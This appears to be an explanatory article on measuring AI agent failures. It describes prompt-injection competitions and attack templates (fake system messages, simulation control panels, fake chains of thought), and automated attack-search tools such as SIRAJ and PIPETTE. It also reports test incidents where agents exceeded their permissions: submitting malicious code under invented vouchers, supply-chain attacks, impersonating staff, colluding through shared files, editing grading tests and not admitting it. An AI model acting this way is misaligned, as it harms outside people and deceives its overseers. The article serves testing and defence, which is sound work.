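*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition with a harder goal. In most scenarios, the injection had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

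The organisers removed only exact duplicates before counting attacks, so changing one character in a successful attack produced another success if it still worked. The published rates imply roughly 1,700 successful attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60 against Opus 4.5, a nearly 30-fold difference. The difference is less than threefold when counting broken scenarios, because attackers broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios used for the comparison and Opus in 13. Even those 13 may not represent 13 separate faults, since the same trick may work in all of them.

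### Attacks that work on several models

Researchers can test whether successful attacks share a fault by trying the same text on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them against the 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models.

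Attacks that had already worked once should succeed more often than an average attempt, but quirks of Opus can't explain such high success rates on other companies' models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that the models may share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

Transfer in the other direction was rare. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1% against Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that only a strong attack gets past a robust model, and a strong attack will usually defeat a weak model too, whatever the reason. Transfer is good evidence that an attack doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities, but weaker evidence that two models fail for the same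 internal reason.

The researchers also looked for templates, attacks that stay almost the same across scenarios. They converted each successful attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and linked any two with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 is identical. They kept the five groups of linked attacks that covered at least three scenarios.

The largest group has 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They share a template that tells the agent it is inside a simulation and presents a fake control panel. Since the scenarios involved different tools and different harmful actions, the fault is unlikely to lie in any one of them. It looks like a systematic fault that affects a whole class of injections, and a developer who patched the 21 scenarios separately would probably leave it in place. However, the 63 successes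 don't show how often the template failed, so it may not work on most runs. Attacks from the competition often failed when the researchers reran them on the same model, so some of the successes were sporadic.

The 2025 contest produced similar templates. In one, attackers only had to fill in the harmful request. That template worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Another common method was to put new rules inside a fake system message, and versions of it worked on every model and in every scenario.

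The five groups in the later competition contain only 117 of the 2,679 attacks, less than 5%. The rest could be separate discoveries or the same few tricks in different words, and a comparison of wording would tend to miss such repeats. Dziemian and colleagues therefore also sorted attacks by strategy. A language model described up to eight strategies in each submission, and a program sorted the roughly 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, which another model and the researchers reduced to 27 strategies. The most successful was a fake chain of thought, in which the injection imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that the harmful action is fine. Both 1,000 and 27 are defensible counts, depending on how much two attacks may differ before they count as separate.

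### How prizes and effort affect the count

The 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes for the total number of successes, for quantity and speed, and for being the first to achieve certain breaks. The prizes for totals gave participants good reason to reuse a working template in every scenario, while the first-break prizes encouraged them to try something new. The later competition had a prize pool of $40,000.

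A few participants can account for much of the result. Each of the four template groups that covered the most scenarios came from a single participant, including all 63 simulation attacks. For some models, the running total of successes rose sharply around the time someone found a template that worked widely. A developer watching that total might have thought the agent had many new faults, when participants were reusing one template.

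Participants also made more attempts against some models than others, with about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 to the 2025 contest late, when participants had already learned what worked, and say this may have raised the success rate of attacks against it. In the later competition, participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer without adaptation.

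These problems probably affect the ranking of models less than the count of faults. The later competition hid the models' names and varied their order, and most models faced between 130 and 160 participants. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it.

They also said they would try to hold new rounds every quarter, with new scenarios and current models. Gray Swan has continued to test models in this format. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) lists Gray Swan's injection arena and a public bug bounty called the IPI Black Challenge among the outside tests of the Beam model before release.

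### Automated search, step by step

Programs can also search for attacks, and their designers can build variety into the search. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, describe a method that needs only an agent's list of tools and the record of what it did. It works as follows:

1. For each broad category of harm, a language model lists specific outcomes that the agent's tools make possible. For leaks of private information, these might be a leaked password and a leaked social security number.
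2. For each outcome, the model writes test cases one at a time. It sees the earlier cases and has to produce one with a different sequence of tool calls or a different hostile element in the environment. These are the seed cases.
3. The agent runs each case, and another model judges whether the harm occurred.
4. If the agent refused, an attacking model reads the trace and works out why. It then chooses from a library of strategies, such as false urgency or a claim of authority, and rewrites the case without changing the intended harm.
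5. The agent runs the new version. The search stops at the first success or after three rewrites.

Zhou and colleagues used SIRAJ to generate 30 cases for each of four harm categories on each of 16 agents, 1,920 in total. A set of 30 contained 28.4 different sequences of tool calls on average. This fell to 18.3 when the generator couldn't see its earlier cases, so seeing them prevented most of the repetition. SIRAJ's advantage over an existing fixed benchmark came mainly from having more cases. With the same total number of cases, SIRAJ averaged 6.6 different sequences per set, compared with 5.8 for the benchmark.

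Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could read the agent's trace. In tests with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and GPT-5-mini as the agent, three independent rewrites succeeded in 34.2% of the cases that the agent had at first refused. This rose to 37.8% when the attacker could see its own earlier versions, and to 45.6% when it could also see the agent's traces. Zhou and colleagues then trained a much smaller attacking model on DeepSeek-R1's successful attempts, which raised the smaller model's success rate from 25.9% to 49.7%.

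These rates leave out cases that worked without a rewrite. Including them raises the small model's rate from 49.7% to 74.7%, which implies that about half of the seed cases succeeded unchanged. Some of these successes may not be serious failures. In one, a user asks the agent to email the user's own social security number to a friend, and many people would expect an assistant to comply.

SIRAJ's search stops after one success, so rewording a working attack can't inflate its total. But different sequences of tool calls can result from the same fault. An agent might leak a password by email, in a chat message and in a calendar entry, each time because it obeys instructions in web pages. The simulated agents also lacked the large file stores and codebases that many real agents work with.

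### Hundreds of findings in three hours

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present a tool that also automates the operator's work. Their employer, the security company Dreadnode, makes the tool. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and an agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the replies and writes up the findings. In a demonstration against Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours without anyone writing code.

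The target was a chat model without tools, so the demonstration provides little evidence about harmful actions by agents. The tool recorded 573 findings from 68 goals, more than eight per goal, because it combined three attack methods with five ways of treating the prompt. One of those five was to leave the prompt unchanged, and attacks that did so still succeeded 80% of the time. Many of the findings for a given goal may therefore reflect a single fault, the model's tendency to help with that goal.

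The overall success rate of 85% also needs care, because it seems to include refused attacks. It matches 573 findings out of 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks fully succeeded and another 20 partly succeeded, which makes 62%. The other 152 findings must come from attacks that the model refused. The lowest severity class also contains exactly 152 findings, so the tool seems to have counted refusals as findings when their harm score was low but not zero.

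Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the model scoring the replies can be wrong and that they didn't compare their agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They also used the same model to attack and to judge. Their claim that the tool reduces weeks of work to hours is plausible for setting up and running attacks, but someone must still read 573 findings and decide how many problems they represent.

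### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

The number of distinct techniques matters most when developers use attacks to train a defence. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from an automated red-teamer called GPT-Red. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a tool that finds more working attacks produces a better defence. Security engineers call this combination of attack (red) and defence (blue) purple teaming.

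The researchers compared two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The training rewards the model for each injection that works, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. The researchers ran both tools against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 task pairs, each with one user task and one attacker task, and kept every injection that worked.

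They then used two methods to train each model to resist the attacks. In supervised training, the model learned to copy what it had done when the data contained no injection. In reinforcement learning, it tried the tasks and received a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

He and colleagues ran the test on 40 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, with three attacks that had not been used in training. One attack used fixed text. The other two were adaptive searches that could make about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives the number of pairs that the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for a new tool the researchers built after seeing the first results.

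| Defended model | Training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. PISmith also broke about twice as many of the training pairs, but its larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

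The evidence for that result is limited, because only the first row shows a large gap. If the two counts in that row came from independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap of 8 or more about one time in ten. In the other rows, the tools differ by one or two pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the tools also found similar numbers of injections (1,783 and 1,671), so those rows barely test whether more attacks help. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection of attacks must produce a better defence, but it doesn't establish that PISmith's attacks are worse training material.

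He and colleagues think both tools kept rewording a few techniques. Each tool has a feature meant to encourage variety, but it operates on the text of the injection. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that their attacking model could satisfy it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences. A defender trained on thousands of such variations might learn to resist one technique and remain vulnerable to the others.

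To measure variety, the researchers had a language model explain how each injection redirected the agent, without mentioning details such as names or account numbers. A program then built a dictionary of techniques from the explanations, choosing entries so that each explanation was close to a combination of a few of them. One entry covers injections that claim the current task is finished and assign another. Another entry covers injections that present the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list.

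For each new attack, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely the dictionary's most relevant entries explain it. The researchers rescaled this rating to a score E between 0 and 1. If a tool keeps finding new techniques, its dictionary should get better at explaining attacks from elsewhere. RL-Hammer's average score on the fixed-text attack levelled off at around 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising after its first two dictionary updates.

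PIPETTE's own attack tool adds this score to the reward:

variety reward = s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A successful attack that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing extra, while one that it half explains earns 0.5. The tool rebuilds the dictionary at intervals, so it can't keep earning the reward by repeating one new trick. Its score on the fixed-text attack reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B.

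PIPETTE gave the best defence in all four setups. It also found the most working injections, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-3.1-8B, so a large collection can still produce a good defence. But He and colleagues recognise that PIPETTE's advantage could come partly from the size of its collection rather than its variety. They also say that nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgement. Both older tools stopped finding new techniques by this measure, so it helps explain why they did worse than PIPETTE, but it is less help in explaining why PISmith did worse than RL-Hammer.

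An agent can also resist attacks by becoming less useful. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from an inability to do anything complicated. PIPETTE therefore uses its own training method, which teaches the defending agent to check whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

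The training also scores individual tokens in the agent's response. For each token, the program calculates how likely the model would be to write it if told to ignore the injection, and how likely if told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection earn a reward. With the full method, both models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before any training.

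The finished defence also did well on larger models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger of the two adaptive searches hijacked 28 of the 40 pairs before training and 2 after. On GPT-OSS-20B, the number fell from 37 to 4.

These counts are also small, and the searches used a weak 4-billion-parameter model to write attacks. The training and test benchmarks share some general-purpose tools, although no task appears in both. He and colleagues ran the attack tool only once, against the undefended model. A second round might have found weaknesses that the training introduced.

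### Technique, cause or fix

Testers can group successful attacks by the technique the attacker used, by the cause inside the system or by the fix that stops them. The groups often differ. Here are five invented findings for the email assistant:

| Finding | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims the user's task is finished | Forwards private mail |
| 2 | Imitates a system message | Forwards private mail |
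| 3 | Poses as a to-do item | Forwards private mail |
| 4 | Claims the user's task is finished | Deletes a contract |
| 5 | Imitates a system message | Deletes a contract |

The five attacks use three techniques, but they may have only one cause, which is that the model obeys instructions in the data it reads. Two fixes in the harness would stop all five, one that blocks forwarding to unknown addresses and one that asks the user before deleting a contract. The number of faults is therefore three, one or two, depending on whether we count techniques, causes or fixes.

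Grouping by technique is most useful for checking how much of the attack space a search has covered, and testers can do it from the text of the attacks. The labels in expert taxonomies are often too broad for this, since all five findings would count as indirect prompt injection. Grouping by technique gives little guidance on repairs. For example, a filter that recognises fake system messages would stop findings 2 and 5 but leave the attacker two other ways to get the same results.

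Grouping successful attacks by cause would be the most informative, but testers usually have to infer the cause of a model's behaviour from indirect evidence, such as an attack that transfers between models or a template that works in many scenarios. In ordinary software, by contrast, a programmer can often point to the faulty line. A proposed cause such as "the model obeys instructions in data" may also describe the problem without explaining it.

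Testers can check a grouping by fix. They apply one fix, rerun every successful attack and group together the ones that stop working. Attacks that succeed only sometimes need several reruns before and after the fix. But the method favours fixes that are too broad. Removing the assistant's access to email, for example, would stop many attacks but make the assistant useless. When the fix is further training, as in PIPETTE, the attacks that stop working may have little in common except that the training happened to cover them.

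### Estimating the chance of a new kind of success

Once the testers have grouped their findings, they will want to know how much the search has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a partial answer. It estimates the probability that the next success will be of a kind nobody has seen yet:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of successes

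Suppose a campaign has produced 20 successful attacks using six techniques.

| Technique | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three techniques (D, E and F) appear only once, so the estimate is 3/20, or 15%. This works because each of those three successes would have used a new technique to someone who had seen only the other 19. That is true of 3 of the 20 successes, so the next success should use a new technique about as often.

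The 15% applies to successes, not attempts. If 3% of attempts succeed, only about 1 attempt in 220 will reveal a new technique. The estimate also doesn't show how many techniques remain, because the missing 15% could be one fairly common technique or a hundred rare ones. If no technique appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but this means only that the chance of finding a new technique is probably small.

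The estimate also depends on how testers group the successes. If they treat every different text as a separate kind, all 20 successes are new and the estimate is 100%. If they group by cause and find only one cause, the estimate is zero.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the successes are independent draws from a fixed mix of techniques, which isn't true of an adaptive search. Suppose a program rewarded for each success finds that technique D works well, and its next 20 successes are all rewordings of D. Only E and F now appear once, so the estimate falls to 2/40, or 5%. It would look as if the testers had found nearly everything, when the program had only stopped looking for new techniques. A search rewarded for novelty, like PIPETTE's, has the opposite bias. It will find many techniques once each, so the estimate will be too high for an attacker who doesn't care about novelty.

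Competitions also break the assumption, because one participant's successes are related to each other. The five template groups in Dziemian and colleagues' data contain 63, 19, 18, 11 and 6 attacks, so counting attacks gives an estimate of zero. Four of the templates were used by one participant each and the fifth by nine, so counting each template once per participant gives 13 discoveries. Four of these are the only discovery of their template, which raises the estimate to 4/13, or 31%. Neither figure is reliable, because the researchers listed only templates that worked in at least three scenarios, which excluded any template with a single success. But counting by participant is closer to what the method requires.

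With an automated tool, testers can do something similar by restarting the search many times, discarding what the tool learned each time, and counting each technique once per restart. This makes the samples more independent, but they still share the tool's biases. If PISmith tends to find the same few techniques each time, twenty restarts will produce a low estimate. That estimate would predict fairly well what PISmith will find next, but it would be a poor guide to what a different attacker might find.

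## Tests in which agents exceeded their permissions without an attacker

In several tests in 2026, agents that nobody had attacked exceeded the test's limits and acted against real people and companies while pursuing an ordinary goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. The published counts are hard to convert into failure rates, partly because many of the agents influenced one another.

### Ten runs out of 122

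In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents had to break into the range and retrieve protected data. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block misuse) and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs.

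In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The failure rate should be based on the 10 runs, because the actions within a run are not separate trials. An agent that has submitted malicious code will probably go on to defend it, so the defence adds little evidence. The number of actions also depends on how the reviewer divides them up. Willison (2026), who quotes from the institute's technical report, reproduces the timeline of an attack on a project that the agent had apparently mistaken for part of the task. The attack lasted about 34.5 hours. One reviewer might record it as a single action and another as a dozen, but both would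 count one run.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works well with small counts, runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. But the average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
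| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2% therefore describes this particular mix of models, and it would have been higher if the institute had run Mythos 5 more often.

Pooling also hides differences between tasks. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that it wrongly implied the agent had to exceed its scope to solve the challenge. Suppose 20 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had the faulty prompt, and the agent misbehaved in 40% of those and 4% of the others. That would also produce about 9 bad runs, but a developer would draw a very different lesson from it than from a steady 21%. AISI's summary doesn't split the 10 runs by prompt or by range.

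It is also debatable how clearly the agents were told the rules. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that OpenAI said its agents had violated internet-access rules. Tricking a maintainer is out of bounds on any reading of the rules. Scorers would need a written rule for milder actions, or the failure rate would depend on who reads the traces.

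### The same risk in simulation

In September, the institute tested for supply-chain attacks, this time entirely in simulation. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with software that the target depends on. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates count completed attacks that nobody had requested, on targets outside the agent's scope. The version of Astra tested was a pre-release one with its cyber classifiers switched off.

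The percentages could come from 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol, or from a larger test. Even with only 48 independent runs per model, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

An agent may behave differently if it can tell it is in a simulation. In an experiment AISI published in April, an agent inside the institute's sandbox identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. The institute also says it can't be certain when the agents in the July test knew they were dealing with real people. Neither test can therefore show how often these models would do the same in ordinary use.

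### Why 1,200 agents may count as five

The intervals above assume that runs are independent. In the July test they weren't, because one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused its accounts and files. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes agents from different runs using a shared repository as a message board, where one asked the others to share any solutions they found.

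The same problem occurred on a much larger scale that month, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the research organisation METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

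That is 58% of the agents, with a 95% interval of 56% to 61% by the usual formula. The interval would be right if the agents had acted independently. If a few messages drew in hundreds of agents, the incident is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

In October, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, asked about 40 agents to find the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The prompt repeatedly told them never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the agents started probing Epoch AI's real website. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up and 487 messages to its staff, some under the names of real employees. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not independently verify this.

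The 36,411 requests are even less like separate trials than the institute's 19 actions, and the agents weren't separate trials either. In a later test on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, one agent shared a technique that another used to complete the task. The second agent's success depended on the first agent's message, so the two results aren't independent evidence of what a single agent would do.

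Statisticians handle such cases with the design effect. Suppose a group contains m agents, each fails with probability p, and r is the correlation between the results of any two of them. If r is 0, one agent's result is no help in predicting another's. If r is 1, they all fail or none does. The variance of the group's failure rate is

p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)r]

For independent runs the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The design effect is the factor in square brackets, 1 + (m − 1)r, and it appears because every pair of agents adds some shared variation. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. For one group of 1,200 agents:

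| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 92 |
| 0.05 | 61 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 241 | 5 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the information. Adding agents to the group doesn't help much, because for any r above zero the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.2, a million agents in one group give no more information than five independent runs.

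Separate groups help far more. If testers split the 1,200 agents into 30 isolated groups of 40, the same r would give a design effect of 8.8, and the test would provide as much information as about 136 independent runs. Testers also need several groups to estimate r. With only one group, they can't tell whether 58% is typical or whether the next 1,200 agents would all ignore the idea.

For the institute's 122 runs, a design effect of 2 would widen the interval to about 4% to 18%. The true design effect could be larger or smaller, since the formula assumes equal-sized groups and the same correlation for every pair, whereas an agent can only use what earlier agents have left behind.

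Messages can also change p itself. An agent that would never attack a company alone might do so after reading another agent's plan. If a product will run as a team of agents, testers should treat the whole team as the test case and run many separate teams. If it will run as a single agent, results from a group that shares messages may be the wrong measurement, however many agents took part.

Incidents at different companies can be correlated too. In May, Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models' cyber capabilities. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular, and that Irregular attributed the Gemini case to the same issue that had affected other labs. Google told TechRadar (*Google’s Gemini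 hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*) that a bug in the test environment had given the agents internet access. These incidents are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency in AI models than independent incidents at the same number of companies would be, though they are good evidence that one faulty environment can affect any model placed in it.

### Counts of cheating

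Agents also break the rules of a test without leaving the test environment. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. CAISI used a language model to search its old logs for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Runs solved by cheating |
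|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a proper repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. They are also averages over several models. All five improper repairs found on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks once each, so its rate was 1%, five times the pooled figure.

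Agents tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. CAISI also found agents editing the tests that would grade their work, but the scoring system restored the tests before grading, so the edits had no effect. The number of successes therefore depends on how well the evaluators built the task as well as on the model, so the number of attempts is often more informative for comparing models.

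The British institute tested newer models and counted attempts to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs in the institute's cyber evaluations, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute counted a run as an attempt to cheat if the agent pursued its goal by doing something that was outside the scope or that the rules expressly forbade. These rates can't be compared with CAISI's 4.8%, because CAISI counted only successes. When the testers questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit what they had done.

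### Sporadic in a run, systematic in a situation

Most of these rates are well below 100%, so the behaviour looks sporadic. Some evidence suggests that it is much more regular within a given situation. On CVE-Bench, CAISI found that several models had exploited loopholes in the same few of 15 tasks. Each loophole is a permanent fault in the task, but whether a model uses it on a given run may still be partly chance.

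An impossible task may have a similar effect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives agents hard or impossible tasks and checks whether they exceed their scope. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Sol's rate varies enormously between tests:

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other model |
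|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber evaluations | An attempt to cheat | 12.6% | Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| AISI, live internet | An unsanctioned action | 3% | Mythos 5, 21% |
| AISI, simulation | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | Astra, 29.2% |
| OpenAI, hard or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | Astra, 0% |

The tests counted different things, so the Sol column alone doesn't prove that the situation matters. The reversal between Sol and Astra is more convincing, because Astra exceeded its permissions far more often than Sol in the institute's simulation and far less often in OpenAI's test. A single number for each model's tendency to break rules can't explain both results. OpenAI based its test on lessons from an incident involving its own agents, and may have trained Astra to avoid that kind of failure. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against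 Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the unfavourable outside findings, although the system card describes them.

Astra's 0% also shows that an impossible task alone doesn't cause the behaviour in every model. AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task legitimately. The Trajectory Labs tests can't isolate the cause, because every agent had both an impossible task and an order never to give up. To separate the two, testers would have to run solvable and unsolvable versions of the task, each with and without the order. They could also add a version that explicitly forbids contact with outsiders, to test whether unclear rules contributed.

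### What the test environment has to prevent

Testers should not rely on an agent's restraint to keep it isolated. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that testers had deliberately given AISI's agents internet access, so the agents never broke out of their sandbox. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time. Trajectory Labs tried to limit the damage by switching to a local copy of Epoch AI's website, but agents still reached the real one. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests that aren't about cybersecurity. The company also admitted that it should have obtained Epoch's permission beforehand.

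Testers can still study this behaviour in a sealed environment. In Trajectory Labs' fully isolated tests, the agents disabled a mock network control in all three complete runs, according to TecnoAndroid. The sample is small, and the result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 37%, but the tests put no outside system at risk.

Each run also needs its own accounts and storage, and testers have to remove whatever it leaves elsewhere before the next one starts. Resetting the agent's container would not have been enough in the institute's test, because the accounts and messages were on a public website. Testers can check whether runs are independent by planting a unique word in one and searching the traces of all the others for it.

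People or software need to monitor a test while it runs. The unsanctioned actions occurred between 25 and 28 July, and AISI discovered them when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It then stopped everything within an hour, so most of the delay came before detection. People could hardly have read the messages as they came in, since NSFOCUS puts the total at over 212,000, or about 1,700 per run. The institute is therefore adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

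Testers should also decide in advance what will make them stop. Trajectory Labs' agents first probed the real website on 20 October, and the company carried on with modified tests. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that it suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. A rule such as "stop all runs after any contact with an outside person or system" would have ended the campaign on 20 October.

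If testers stop at the first failure and estimate the failure rate as one divided by the number of runs, the estimate will be too high on average. With a true rate of 5%, it averages about 16%, because an early failure gives a very high estimate. A range is safer. If the first failure comes on run 20, the data are compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 18%. Testers also can't count runs they cut short as failure-free, since the agent might have misbehaved later. If they need a more precise estimate, they can repair the environment and start a new series in simulation.

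## Planning a test campaign around the two kinds of failure

Suppose a team can run the email assistant 3,000 times. If it tried 3,000 different cases once each, it would get a precise average failure rate but wouldn't know which failures repeat. If it ran 30 cases 100 times each, it would know those 30 well but learn little about any others. A reasonable compromise is to look for failures with single runs, and to repeat a case only when knowing whether the failure recurs would affect what the team does next. The campaign below and its results are invented.

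| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Run 600 varied cases once | 600 |
| Rerun the 48 that fail, ten times each | 480 |
| Rerun 50 that pass, ten times each | 500 |
| Find what triggers the systematic faults | 252 |
| Test the repairs of those faults on unseen variants | 300 |
| Compare a sporadic failure before and after its repair | 868 |
| Total | 3,000 |

### Finding and sorting the failures

The 600 cases mix ordinary requests with malicious instructions hidden in emails and invitations. The assistant fails 48 of them, or 8%. The 95% interval for its failure rate on similar cases that the team didn't write is about 6% to 10%.

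The team then runs each of the 48 ten more times from a clean start. It leaves the first run out of the count.

| Failures in ten reruns | Cases | Failures in total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 18 | 178 |
| 3 to 8 | 11 | 55 |
| 1 or 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 0 | 7 | 0 |

The 18 cases in the top row are probably systematic faults, but the boundary is approximate. A case with p = 0.5 would reach the top row about 1% of the time, and a case with p = 0.9 would miss it 26% of the time. For the 11 cases in the second row, the team should compare the failed traces with the successful ones before calling the failures random, in case an unrecorded condition separates them.

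The seven cases that never failed again could still fail in later runs, because ten runs without a failure are consistent with a p of up to about 26%. The scorer may also have been wrong the first time, so the team should read the original traces before doing more runs.

The team uses the next 500 runs to retest cases that passed, picking 50 of the 552 at random and running each ten times. Eleven of the 50 (22%) fail at least once, with 20 failures in all. This suggests that about 120 of the 552 would fail at least once in ten runs (the 95% interval is roughly 70 to 195). On that estimate, the first pass missed more than twice as many cases that can fail as it found. Few of those missed are likely to be systematic faults, because a case with p = 0.9 has only a 10% chance of passing once.

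The missed cases also add to the total harm. In another pass over all 600 cases, the 48 that had failed would produce about 25 failures (48 × 52%) and the 552 that had passed would produce about 22 (552 × 4%), almost half of the total.

These two figures add up to 47, close to the 48 failures in the first pass. A total of 20 or 90 would have been a reason to suspect that the model or the environment had changed between the two stages. The check works only if the team chose the 50 passing cases at random. Choosing cases that looked risky might uncover more failures, but the team couldn't scale the result up to all 552 passing cases.

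### More cases or more repeats

Whether to add cases or repeats depends on what the team wants to know. Suppose it wants the average failure rate and can run N cases K times each. The observed rate for a case differs from its true p by chance, with variance p(1 − p)/K. The true p also varies from case to case. If the team draws the cases independently, the variance of the overall average is
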